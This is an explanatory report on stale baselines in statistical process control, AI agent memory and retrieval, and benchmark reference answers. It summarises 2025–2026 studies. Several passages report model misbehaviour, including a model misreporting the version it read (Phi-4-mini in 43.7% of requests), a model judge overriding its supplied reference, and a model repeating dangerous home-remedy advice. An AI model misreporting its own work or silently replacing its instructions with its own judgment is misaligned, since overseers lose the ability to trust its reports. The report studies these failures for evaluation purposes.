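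Now suppose the process has settled at 114 and varies as much as before. New limits would be 98 and 130, and a reading of 120 would be ordinary. With the old limits, more than a third of ordinary readings would trigger an alarm, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A fall to 96 would not trigger one, despite being a large drop from the new level. Whether the alarm at 120 was justified therefore depends on whether the process had already moved, and a reviewer cannot tell that from the reading alone.

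### An unusual case or a changed normal

Park, Chiang and Milani (2025) call this problem *drift-anomaly ambiguity* in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*. While a process moves from one normal pattern to another, the data look partly like both. Recurring faults can also look like the start of a new normal pattern.

Later readings often help. If 101 and 97 follow the 120, the 120 was probably a single odd event. If 113 and 116 follow, the level has probably changed. A system that has to decide immediately doesn't have those readings.

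Park and colleagues' method, AnDri, keeps a list of normal patterns and switches them on and off. Each pattern has one threshold for how closely new data must match it and another for how often it must have occurred recently to stay active. AnDri compares new data only with the most similar active pattern. This helps with patterns that are common for a short time but rare overall. In a heart trace, for example, a fast rhythm is normal while someone is running, even if they stand still for most of the day. Heavy rain in Wabush, Canada, is normal in August, but a method that compares it with the whole year will flag it. AnDri performed as well as or better than eight other methods on six real datasets, with the clearest gains on data that tracked a single measurement and had short, recurring normal patterns.

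However, a frequent pattern is not necessarily legitimate. A thief who uses a stolen card in Lisbon every day produces much the same record as a customer who has moved there. If the thief continues long enough, any method that learns from recent frequency may accept the payments as normal. The bank can distinguish the two only with information outside the payment data, such as the customer's new address or her answer to a telephone call.

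Müller (2025) argues in *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* that whether something is an anomaly depends on what the alarm is for, so it cannot be determined from the data alone. A shop's lack of sales on 4 July may look like a failure to someone who doesn't know it was closed for the holiday. In another example, a laboratory freezer normally stays at −81°C. A power cut caused a brief reading below that, and an open door later let the temperature rise to between −74°C and −72°C. Both readings were statistically extreme, but probably only the open door mattered to the people responsible for the contents. Müller therefore wants systems to use such outside information and learn from people's responses to earlier alarms.

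### When to recalculate the limits

*Re-baselining* means replacing an old baseline with one computed from newer data. The second guide in NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* series sets three conditions for doing this on a control chart, all of which must hold:

- the chart shows a statistically significant improvement or deterioration;
- staff can identify a real change in the process that caused it;
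- the change has lasted for an appropriate number of readings.

The guide illustrates the risks with dice, whose scores stand for successful patient outcomes. The first 15 scores come from an ordinary die. The next 12 come from the same die with 20 added to each score, as if a new treatment had worked. The last three come from a die showing only 4, 5 and 6, with 10 added to each score, so they fall to between 14 and 16.

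An analyst called Reluctant never recalculates the limits. For a fair die, the original limits would be about −2 and 9 in the long run, so scores of 14 to 16 still look like a great success, although the treatment has lost much of its effect. Limits based on the improved period would be about 18 and 29, and the same scores would trigger an alarm. A second analyst, Shifty, recalculates after only four improved readings, without asking the staff. These limits are unreliable, and three later readings trigger alarms although the die and the 20 added to each roll have not changed. A third, Measured, talks to the team, waits until the improvement has lasted, and then recalculates from the date the treatment began.

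The guide's flow chart gives no exact number of readings. In *Application of Statistical Process Control Charts Rules, An Art or Science?* (Bahuleyan, 2025), members of the NHS team say there is no formula. They suggest waiting for at least eight readings after a change, ideally 15 to 20, and applying the same rules every time. NHS Education for Scotland prefers to keep the original limits during an improvement project, provided the original period was stable, and to recalculate them only when there is enough evidence of a lasting change.

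Requiring a known cause is the most useful of the three conditions for a reviewer, who can check it later. If the record contains only new limits and a date, nobody can tell a careful recalculation from an attempt to silence an inconvenient alarm.

### How re-baselining can hide a deterioration

A lasting deterioration can meet all three NHS conditions for recalculating limits. Suppose the average wait in an emergency department rises from 100 to 114 minutes after the hospital closes a ward. The rise is statistically clear, has a known cause, and has continued for months. An analyst who follows the flow chart will recalculate the limits, and a day with an average wait of 120 minutes will no longer trigger an alarm. The new limits match the department's current performance, but patients are still waiting longer than they did before the ward closed.

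The mistake is to use one baseline both to notice the next change, which requires current limits, and to judge whether the present level is acceptable, which requires a fixed standard. The hospital should therefore keep its target for waiting times separate from the limits and never alter it when recalculating them. It also helps to follow Bahuleyan's advice and show the periods before and after a recalculation on the same chart, so that readers can see the step from 100 to 114.

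Automatic re-baselining is riskier because nobody has to approve it. The kidney alert recalculates its baseline with every test. Suppose the invented patient, whose result of 150 µmol/L triggered an alert, has a second result of 150 more than a week later. By then the first result is part of the reference data and has raised the median, so the ratio falls from 1.56 to 1.33. The long-window criterion no longer produces an alert, although the patient has not recovered. After a year of results at 150, the median is also 150 and the ratio is 1.

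A slow rise may never trigger the alert. If a patient has monthly tests and creatinine doubles steadily over two years, each new result is only about 1.2 times the median of the previous year. Missing this rise is defensible in an alert for acute injury, but a doctor who takes the absence of alerts as a sign of stable kidney function will be mistaken. Comparing each result with a fixed starting value as well would show the ratio climbing to 2.

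## AI agents that act on facts that have been superseded

AI agents depend on many facts that change suddenly rather than gradually, such as prices, refund limits and access rights. Agents often act some time after reading these facts, and by then newer ones may have replaced them.

### Where an agent gets its facts

The language model inside an agent learned some facts from training text that ends at a certain date. When later events make those facts outdated, what the model learned doesn't change until the developer trains it again. Facts learned in training are the hardest for a reviewer to trace, because the model produces them without opening a document that would appear in a log. Models used as judges have the same weakness when they rely on facts from their own training.

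Many agents also keep a *memory*, a store of notes from earlier sessions. A note becomes outdated when the user's life changes, and users rarely point out which notes no longer hold. For example, someone who told an assistant in spring that they cycle to work may mention a broken leg in autumn without saying that they have stopped cycling.

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches. The search usually ranks texts by their similarity to the question, and an old policy can resemble the question as closely as its replacement does.

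Information in the current conversation, including tool results, can also become outdated. If a task takes hours, a price that the agent looked up in the first step may have changed by the last. Users also introduce outdated facts by assuming them in their questions.

An outdated internal wiki played a part in an outage at Amazon's online shop that became public in March 2026. According to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from the wiki. The company calls this a user error unrelated to AI, but says its systems allowed the error to have too broad an impact. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replies that only one incident involved AI tools. Even by Amazon's account, the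 people who maintained the wiki, designed the tool or built the systems could each have prevented or limited the outage, but the term "user error" refers only to the engineer.

### Three moments in one refund

A reviewer needs to know when the agent read a fact, when it made the decision and when the action took effect. Suppose an agent reads at 9:00 that a shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase. At 10:00 it approves a refund for a 20-day-old purchase. At 11:00 the shop cuts the limit to 14 days, and at 12:00 its payment software sends the money.

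| Time | Event | Limit in force | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent reads the limit | 30 days | yes |
| 10:00 | The agent approves the refund | 30 days | yes, and also correct |
| 11:00 | The shop changes the limit | 14 days | only if someone considers the refunds already approved |
| 12:00 | The software pays the refund | 14 days | depends on which refunds the new limit covers and who could have checked |

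The change at 11:00 cannot make the approval at 10:00 wrong. The payment was a mistake only if the new limit covers every refund that the shop has not yet paid. If it covers only later purchases or requests, the customer is still entitled to the money. A record of a rule should therefore state which cases the rule covers as well as its validity period.

Suppose the shop did mean the new limit to apply to every unpaid refund. The agent relied on a figure that was an hour old, but it would have found the same 30-day limit if it had read the policy again at 10:00. Only a check between 11:00 and 12:00 could have revealed the change, so the duty to check lay with whoever controlled the refund during that hour. The shop could have built a check into its payment software. The person who changed the limit was in an even better position to check, because they knew about the change and could have searched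 once for all approved but unpaid refunds. The agent had this duty only if the shop had left it in charge of the refund until payment.

Looking up the limit before payment easily passes the test for a duty to check. If the shop changes its limit twice a year on average, the chance of a change in the three hours after 9:00 is about 0.07%. With £60 at stake, the expected loss from not checking is about 4 pence, and an automatic look-up costs far less.

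### A check at the moment of effect

It is better for the payment software to check whether the purchase is within the current limit than to check whether anyone has edited the policy page since the agent read it. An edit may only correct a spelling mistake, and software that stops at every edit will hold up refunds that are still due.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared such checks on sixteen kinds of action in computer systems, such as deleting a file or granting access. The researchers changed the data just before the action took effect, sometimes making the action unsafe and sometimes not. With no check, 45.5% of actions were unsafe. The figure was the same when the software checked first and acted in a separate step, because the researchers deliberately changed the data between the two steps. The figure therefore reflects the design of the test,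 not how often data changes at that moment in practice.

When the check and the action formed a single step, no unsafe action got through under the specified conditions, but some checks also blocked safe actions. In 1,600 trials with a harmless change, a check for any change in the system blocked every action, a check for a change to the relevant record blocked 80%, and a check of the condition itself blocked none.

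A condition check covers only the conditions someone wrote down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside those conditions, and the check missed all five. Similarly, a shop that checks only the refund limit might refund a customer whose bank has already returned the money.

Safety also depends on where the software gets the version number. When it used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions. When it used its own record of what the model had read, none did. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had read. A reviewer should therefore take the version from the software's log, not from the agent's account.

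### Sending news to decisions already made

A last-minute check can stop a wrong payment, but it helps little when a diner has already arrived at a closed restaurant. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026) study how to alert an AI agent to news that affects an earlier decision while there is still time to change it, in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*. In their example, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces work at a substation that will cut the power from 19:50. The substation supplies the restaurant's district, but the notice doesn't mention the restaurant.

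More recent evidence at 13:05 would not have helped. If a fact changes at a constant average rate *λ*, the chance that it still holds when the action takes effect is

e^(−*λ* × time from reading to decision) × e^(−*λ* × time from decision to action).

Reading the fact again just before deciding removes the risk that it has changed since the first reading, but not the risk that it will change after the decision. On the refund's timetable, a price that changes every ten hours on average has a 74% chance of staying the same from the 9:00 reading until 12:00. Reading it again at 10:00 raises the chance to 82%, a limit that Merimi and colleagues call the *freshness ceiling*. Only news that arrives after the decision can reduce the remaining risk.

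Their method uses a *decision ledger*, which works as follows:

1. When the agent decides, the ledger stores its choice, the alternatives, the evidence, the time of the action and the last moment for changing the decision.
2. The model writes three to eight *watch conditions*, which describe events that would spoil the plan, such as a power cut at the substation.
3. When news arrives, a search program compares it with all open decisions and attaches it to the three that match best.
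4. At the deadline, the model reads the attached news and either keeps its choice or switches to an alternative.

With a watch condition about changes to the refund limit, the 11:00 announcement could have reached the approval before the money went out.

The researchers tested the method on invented decisions and news. In one set, 64 of 128 decisions should have changed. Half of the decisive notices named neither the chosen option nor anything mentioned in the decision, as with the substation. The last three columns show how often each model's final decision was right.

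| News compared with | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news delivered | none | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Text of the decision | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Decision and all background facts | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Decision and watch conditions | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| All news delivered, no comparison | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

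The first row shows 50% because no decision changes without news, and half of the decisions should stand. Using all the background facts also delivered 89 of 96 misleading notices, compared with 20 when using watch conditions. The extra misleading notices made little difference to Claude, but Ministral did better with fewer of them.

Many of the remaining errors were about time. When Qwen3-235B and Ministral received only the news related to each plan, they abandoned every plan that would begin after the disruption ended. Claude kept all of these plans. An agent that made this mistake with the refund would cancel it as soon as the 14-day limit was announced, without checking whether the limit covered earlier purchases.

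Real news is longer and vaguer than these notices. The ledger also treats everything it delivers as true, so a false notice could overturn a sound decision. The ledger would help a reviewer distinguish an agent that never received the news from one that received it and misjudged it.

### When the agent has both the old fact and the new one

In the refund case, the agent had no chance to use the new limit. An agent can also be given the new fact and still use the old one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small models numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When given the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B,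 and in all 50 errors the model gave the outdated answer.

In a separate test, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), even though the retrieved text always included the newest statement.

The outdated answers often matched general knowledge, while the new ones contradicted it. For example, an early statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one named Thomas Kyd. The models may have relied on their training as well as the older statement, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Either way, a reviewer who finds the new fact among the retrieved documents cannot assume that the agent used it.

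Those statements contradicted each other openly. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested conflicts that nobody spells out, like the one between the broken leg and cycling to work. Their benchmark has 400 invented scenarios, each placed in a long history of conversations, and 1,200 questions. Each scenario has three kinds of question, shown here for the cyclist:

- *state resolution*: does the user still cycle to work?
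- *premise resistance*: since the user cycles every day, what would be a good maintenance plan for the bike?
- *implicit policy adaptation*: how should I commute this week?

Half of the scores come from conflicts about a single attribute, such as two different home cities. The other half come from conflicts in which a change in one attribute undermines another, as the injury does with cycling. The table averages the two.

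| Model | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
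| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Models that recognised an outdated memory often failed to act on the update. In conflicts about a single attribute, Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of the changes when asked directly but took only 39% into account when asked for practical help. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% but corrected the user's outdated assumption in only 30% of cases.

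Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system, to find out where updates were lost. For the practical questions, its search found the new information 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The problem began when the system stored the new information. It found the matching old note in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update, so most stayed in memory beside the new ones.

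The researchers' prototype, CUPMEM, decides whether to keep, replace or retire old notes as soon as new information arrives. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It was much better at recognising outdated notes than at acting on current ones, scoring only 32% on the practical questions for single-attribute conflicts and 43% for the others.

Some of the scenarios are open to dispute. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot. This is meant to show that they have moved, but they could be on holiday. A question about bicycle maintenance might also mean that a broken leg has healed. In both cases, an assistant could reasonably ask the user. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Size alone may not solve the problem, though. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) cites an earlier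 comparison of four model families, which found that larger models can be more susceptible to conflicting evidence.

### Replacing a fact when a new value arrives

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, proposes that software should retire old facts by a fixed rule instead of leaving the choice to a language model. His system, MemStrata, breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "refund policy", "limit in days" and "30". It then follows these steps:

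1. Look for an active entry with the same subject and relation.
2. If there is none, store the statement as a new entry.
3. If there is one with the same object, treat the statement as a repetition.
4. If the object is different, give the old entry an end date, link it to the new entry and make the new entry active.
5. When a question arrives, search only the active entries.

The rule ignores how similar two statements are, because a contradiction can look more like the original than a repetition does. "The limit is 30 days" and "The limit is 14 days" differ by one number, while a repetition may use entirely different words. In Yadav's test pairs, contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 and repetitions 0.80.

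Yadav tested MemStrata on four sets of 20 to 30 changes to software projects, such as renaming a function. MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% to 43% for ordinary retrieval. Much of this gap arose because the model using ordinary retrieval often declined to answer. When that model had to answer, it was right 63% to 85% of the time and gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time. MemStrata gave the outdated value 0% to 3% of the time.

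Yadav developed the system, and the test sentences suited his rule because each old and new version differed in only one value. The rule worked for about 97% of them, but on messier text the software could extract what it needed only about 44% of the time. The tests also treated the order in which information arrived as the order of events. If an employee uploads last year's policy by mistake, the software could replace the current 14 days with the old 30, unless it compares validity periods as well as recording dates.

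Some memory libraries let a language model update entries, which can handle freer wording but may leave a misleading record. In *StaleBench* (2026), a smaller model changed an entry's label during an update but not its text, so the two no longer matched.

MemStrata keeps the old entries, so a reviewer could in principle see that the limit was 30 days at 10:00 and 14 days at 12:00. Yadav has not yet tested searches for what was true at a past time. The entries also don't show which decisions relied on the old limit.

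### Marking what depended on the old fact

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, link each stored fact to the conclusions and decisions that depend on it. In the refund case, the 30-day limit supports the conclusion that the purchase qualifies, and the approval uses that conclusion. When the new limit arrives, the system would do the following:

1. A language model compares the new fact with stored entries and identifies those it replaces. The software marks the 30-day limit as *superseded*.
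2. The software follows the links from that entry and marks the conclusion it supported as *needs verification*.
3. It marks the approval that used this conclusion as *historical only*, which means that the agent should use it mainly for questions about the past.
4. If several links lead to the same entry, the software applies the most restrictive label. Entries that no link reaches stay *active*.
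5. When someone asks a question, a language model checks whether it assumes a superseded fact. If so, the software adds the current fact to the agent's instructions.

The method builds on *truth maintenance systems*, which researchers developed in the 1970s to record the reasons for each conclusion and withdraw it if a reason failed.

In 100 invented cases with three questions each, PACMI made 3 errors and its strongest rival made 29. The difference came entirely from the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact. Removing the check in step 5 raised PACMI's errors on those questions from 3 to 50. When PACMI didn't follow the links, its errors on all 300 questions rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Each case had just six old entries and the model usually received the new fact anyway, so the links might matter more in a larger memory.

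Wang and colleagues also supplied the links themselves, and they acknowledge that extracting links from ordinary text is an unsolved problem. But their results support keeping old entries, because a rival system that overwrote them answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly.

With accurate links, a reviewer could list every approval that relied on the 30-day limit, including refunds nobody has questioned. But a missing link would make an affected approval look sound, so the reviewer should separately search the payment records for refunds that the agent approved before 11:00 and the payment software paid afterwards, on purchases more than 14 days old. The labels alone would not have stopped the payment, because they affect what the agent retrieves from memory but not what the payment software does.

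## When the reviewer's own reference answer is wrong

A shop can test its refund chatbot on a few hundred past requests by comparing its decisions with a stored list of the right ones. Each entry on the list is a *reference answer*, the answer an evaluator treats as right when scoring a system. Like any other baseline, a reference answer can be outdated, based on a misread rule or simply mistaken. When it is wrong, the evaluator can mark a right decision as the chatbot's error.

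### What a score measures

Researchers compare systems on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test questions with reference answers. If the answer is a number, the scoring software usually accepts any response within a set tolerance. If the answer is a name or a sentence, a model often judges whether the response states the same fact. The score is the share of responses that match, which equals the share that are right only if the reference answers are right.

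*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark released in 2023 whose reference answer for the most populous country is China. A model that answers "India", which was right by 2025, loses the point.

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's reference answers are outdated. A system that gives the current answer to every question scores 90%. A system whose knowledge stopped on the day someone wrote the reference answers scores 100%, although a tenth of its answers are now wrong, and updating it would lower its score.

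Outdated reference answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a current system answers 95% of all questions correctly by today's facts, and its mistakes never happen to match an outdated answer. If 90% of the reference answers are still right, it scores 95% of 90%, or 85.5%. A frozen system that knew 88% of the answers on the day they were written scores 88%, but only 79.2% of its answers are still right. The current system scores 2.5 points lower even though it is almost 16 points more accurate. Adding ten points to every score would not fix the ranking, because the frozen system lost nothing to the outdated answers.

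### How many reference answers are outdated

Jiang and colleagues examined five widely used benchmarks of factual questions. They proceeded in three steps:

1. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, those with a factual answer that can change.
2. On 18 and 19 July 2025, software searched Wikipedia and, where that was not enough, the wider web for the current answer.
3. A model judge compared the search answer, the reference answer and the responses of eight language models.

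The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Of these, reference differs from search | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

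The figures for BoolQ and Natural Questions are probably wrong, because they conflict with the study's other results. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini matched the search answer 77.8% of the time, the reference answer 73.3%, and only the search answer 17.1%. It must therefore have matched both on 60.7% of the questions, only the reference answer on 12.7%, and neither on 9.6%. Even if the two answers differed every time the model matched neither, they could differ on at most 39% of the questions. For Natural Questions, the same calculation shows that they must differ on at least 35%, not 24.2%. Both doubtful figures also match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on those benchmarks to the second decimal place, which suggests a copying error. The other three figures are consistent with the calculation to within about one percentage point.

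The study offers little evidence that older benchmarks are more outdated, despite BoolQ's high figure. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA were released five years apart but are outdated to almost the same degree.

Some of the differences also come from errors in the search answers. Reviewers checked 105 of these answers and found 89.5% accurate. The model that decided when to stop searching the web had instructions to reject evidence for its age only if it was more than ten years out of date. Wikipedia supplied the answer to 22.3% of the questions, so these instructions affected most of the rest. Some of the answers that Jiang and colleagues used to detect outdated references may therefore have been outdated themselves.

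### Lost points and undeserved points

Jiang and colleagues measure the harm to a model in two ways. One is the *evaluation misleading rate*, the share of time-sensitive questions on which the model matches the search answer but not the reference answer, and so loses a point it deserved. This rate was 17% to 24% for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the benchmark, and 9% to 11% for the smaller and less knowledgeable Llama 3.2.

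Models also gain points for outdated answers that match outdated references. The *temporal alignment gap* accounts for both effects. It is the score against the search answers minus the score against the reference answers. On the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini unfairly lost 24.1% of the points and gained 11.0%, so the gap was 13.0 percentage points. Only about a tenth of the benchmark is time-sensitive, so the model's overall score was about 1.3 percentage points too low. That error is small for a single system, but it could matter when comparing two systems a point apart.

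The gap was positive in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, it reversed the ranking of two models. Llama 3.1 scored 70.0% and Qwen2.5-14B scored 59.1% against the reference answers, but they scored 57.6% and 63.8% against the search answers.

These measures test whether an answer was correct, not whether it was reasonable. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and had no search engine in this test, so it could not have known what changed in 2024. Anyone reviewing a past decision should use the reference answer that was correct at the time.

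The researchers also report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance as the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. If two people agree on 90% of yes-or-no questions and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. In the main text, the researchers report that kappa between the reference and search answers is mostly below 0.6, and they take this as a sign that the references are outdated. In an appendix, they report that it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and they take this as a sign that the search was reliable. Agreement can't establish either conclusion, because it doesn't show which answer is wrong when the two differ.

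Kappa between the models and the reference answers was below zero, which means they agreed less than chance would produce. This is hard to reconcile with the percentages of reference answers the models matched, which ranged from 15% to 73% and are the safer guide.

### Reference decisions that break the policy

Some reference answers become outdated, while others are wrong from the start. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which a system applies a written policy to a case. When they suspected an error, they traced the reference answer back to the policy text, ran the program that had produced the answer, and changed one element at a time to see the effect.

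RuleArena Tax, a set of 300 American tax returns, is a clear example. The tax form tells people to subtract their credits from their tax and enter zero if the result is negative, but the program that calculated the reference answers leaves out the second step. In one case the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, so the result is −$1,090 and the form requires a zero. The taxpayer's other taxes exceed their payments by $703, so they owe $703. The program instead carries the −$1,090 forward and calculates a refund of $387, so a system that follows the form is marked wrong.

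Restoring the zero changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai then rescored the existing responses of three language models.

| Model | Right by the old references | Right by the new references | Newly accepted | Newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 25 | 0 |

The three models gave 81 responses to the 27 affected cases, and 61 of those responses (about three-quarters) turned out to be right. The gap between Haiku and Gemma shrank from 14 cases to 4, so most of Haiku's apparent lead came from the faulty references.

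Xiao and Cai reviewed the working behind all 62 changed judgements. In 48 of the 61 newly accepted responses, the model explicitly applied the rule about zero. In the other 13, it reached a subtotal of zero without explaining why. The one newly rejected response also had a subtotal of zero, but other calculations brought its final figure back to the old reference answer, so the old scoring accepted it by accident.

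Running the original program again would not have exposed the error, because it would have left out the same instruction. Xiao and Cai observed this in OpenExempt, a benchmark about which property a bankrupt person can keep. Its program reproduced every published value, including the inconsistent ones. A second run can confirm that nobody altered a reference answer, but checking whether the answer was right requires comparing it with the policy.

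Xiao and Cai acknowledge that their audit has limits. They used language models to help compare policies with reference answers, and no separate person or subject expert ruled on the results. For some comparisons, they did not record which model they used. They classified the working in the tax cases in a single pass, while they could see the scores. They also chose many of the cases they examined, so the findings cannot be used to estimate how common errors are in any benchmark.

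These weaknesses matter less for the 27 tax cases, because anyone can read the instruction and repeat the subtraction. But the new reference answers may also be wrong. All 300 calculations use zero in place of a missing form, and 21 use a rule for low earnings that the documents given to the models do not fully state.

### Right references and faulty scoring

A correct response can also be marked wrong when the reference answer is correct. LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, includes tax calculations where an answer counts as correct if it is within about 10% of the reference answer. Its scoring software deletes the decimal point before comparing the numbers. In one case the reference answer was $259,487, and the software read the model's answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713.

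If *p* is the model's answer and *r* the reference answer, the software accepts the response when

|*p*/(*r* + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1.

This formula rejects a correct answer of zero. When *r* is zero, the left side is 1 if *p* is 0 and 9 if *p* is 1, and no whole-number value of *p* passes.

Xiao and Cai corrected both faults without changing the responses or the reference answers, and the three models' scores rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. A reviewer who sees a system fail nine out of ten simple calculations should suspect the scoring first. Reading a few of the rejected responses would have revealed this fault.

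A reviewer can detect some faults in a set of reference answers without knowing the right answers. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a system can tell if a sequence of actions broke a policy. Within each of 60 groups of records in one test set, the text is identical but the reference answers conflict. Any system that gives the same response to the same text must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 reference answers. Xiao and Cai do not count these 61 as errors, because details missing from the text might explain the conflicts, but a system given only the text cannot use those details.

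### Model judges that ignore the reference

The scoring methods above assume that whoever compares the answers uses the reference, but model judges don't always do so. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, they substituted either a random name of the same kind or a plausible one, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. They also wrote one response matching the original reference and one matching the replacement.

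The judge had to say whether a response was correct according to the supplied reference. With Lehmann as the reference, it should accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon". A judge that relied entirely on its own knowledge would do the opposite and score 0%, while a judge that rejected both would score 50%.

The researchers tested 13 models on questions from four datasets. The largest drops came on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows the accuracy of five of the judges, first with the original references and then with the replacements.

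| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The judges most often failed by rejecting a response that matched the replacement. An inability to compare two answers does not explain this, because the drop almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer to the question. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person, about whom the judge probably knew more, and smaller for facts that change quickly.

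If judges hold weaker beliefs about changing facts, as Lee and colleagues suggest, they will be more inclined to follow an outdated reference and mark a current answer wrong. They are more likely to override the reference on settled facts, where it is less likely to be outdated.

Changing the instructions helped only a little. With random replacements on SciQ, telling GPT-4o more directly to follow the reference reduced its drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did help with plausible replacements on all four datasets.

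Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of model judges, but their results make this doubtful, because GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset. An evaluator should therefore test the judge in use, which takes only a few dozen questions with deliberately replaced reference answers.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found the same tendency without planting wrong references. They had GPT-4o and human reviewers check 50 responses against reference answers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human reviewer and 0.90 between human reviewers. In some of the cases where GPT-4o and the human disagreed, GPT-4o had followed its own knowledge instead of the reference answer.

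In one example, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". The tested model had received a deliberately absurd text that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The model repeated this advice and said that most causes of sudden tooth pain can be treated at home. The human reviewers marked the response correct because it agreed with the reference. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

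### When a judge should override the reference

Whether GPT-4o made a mistake depends on what the evaluator asked. It broke its instructions if it was asked whether the response matched the reference, but its objection was the most important part of its review if the question was whether anyone should follow the advice. When one verdict has to answer both questions, nobody can tell afterwards which one it answered.

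The same distinction applies to the systems under test. BoolQ was designed to test reading, so each question normally comes with a passage. When GPT-4o-mini was given the passage, its temporal alignment gap changed from +4.4 to −14.9 points, as its answers moved from current facts towards old ones. In a reading test, the passage is the agreed baseline, so a model that contradicts it fails even if the passage is out of date. Jiang and colleagues instead describe the model as misled by outdated text.

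Lee and colleagues argue that a judge told to follow the reference should always do so. That is the right default, because a score is hard to interpret if the judge silently replaces some of the references with its own answers. But a judge that notices an apparent error should report it separately. An evaluator could ask for both a verdict based on the supplied reference and a warning if that reference looks wrong.

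A warning is usually better than an automatic override. For example, suppose a judge objects to 80% of wrong reference answers and mistakenly objects to 5% of right ones.

| Wrong references in 1,000 | Objections to wrong references | Objections to right references | Effect of overriding every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 35 fewer wrong references |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | about 42 more wrong references |

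Overriding helps only if more than about 6% of the references are wrong, and the evaluator normally doesn't know that share. A person who investigates the objections can correct the wrong references without changing the right ones. In the first row, that person would read 125 cases instead of 1,000.

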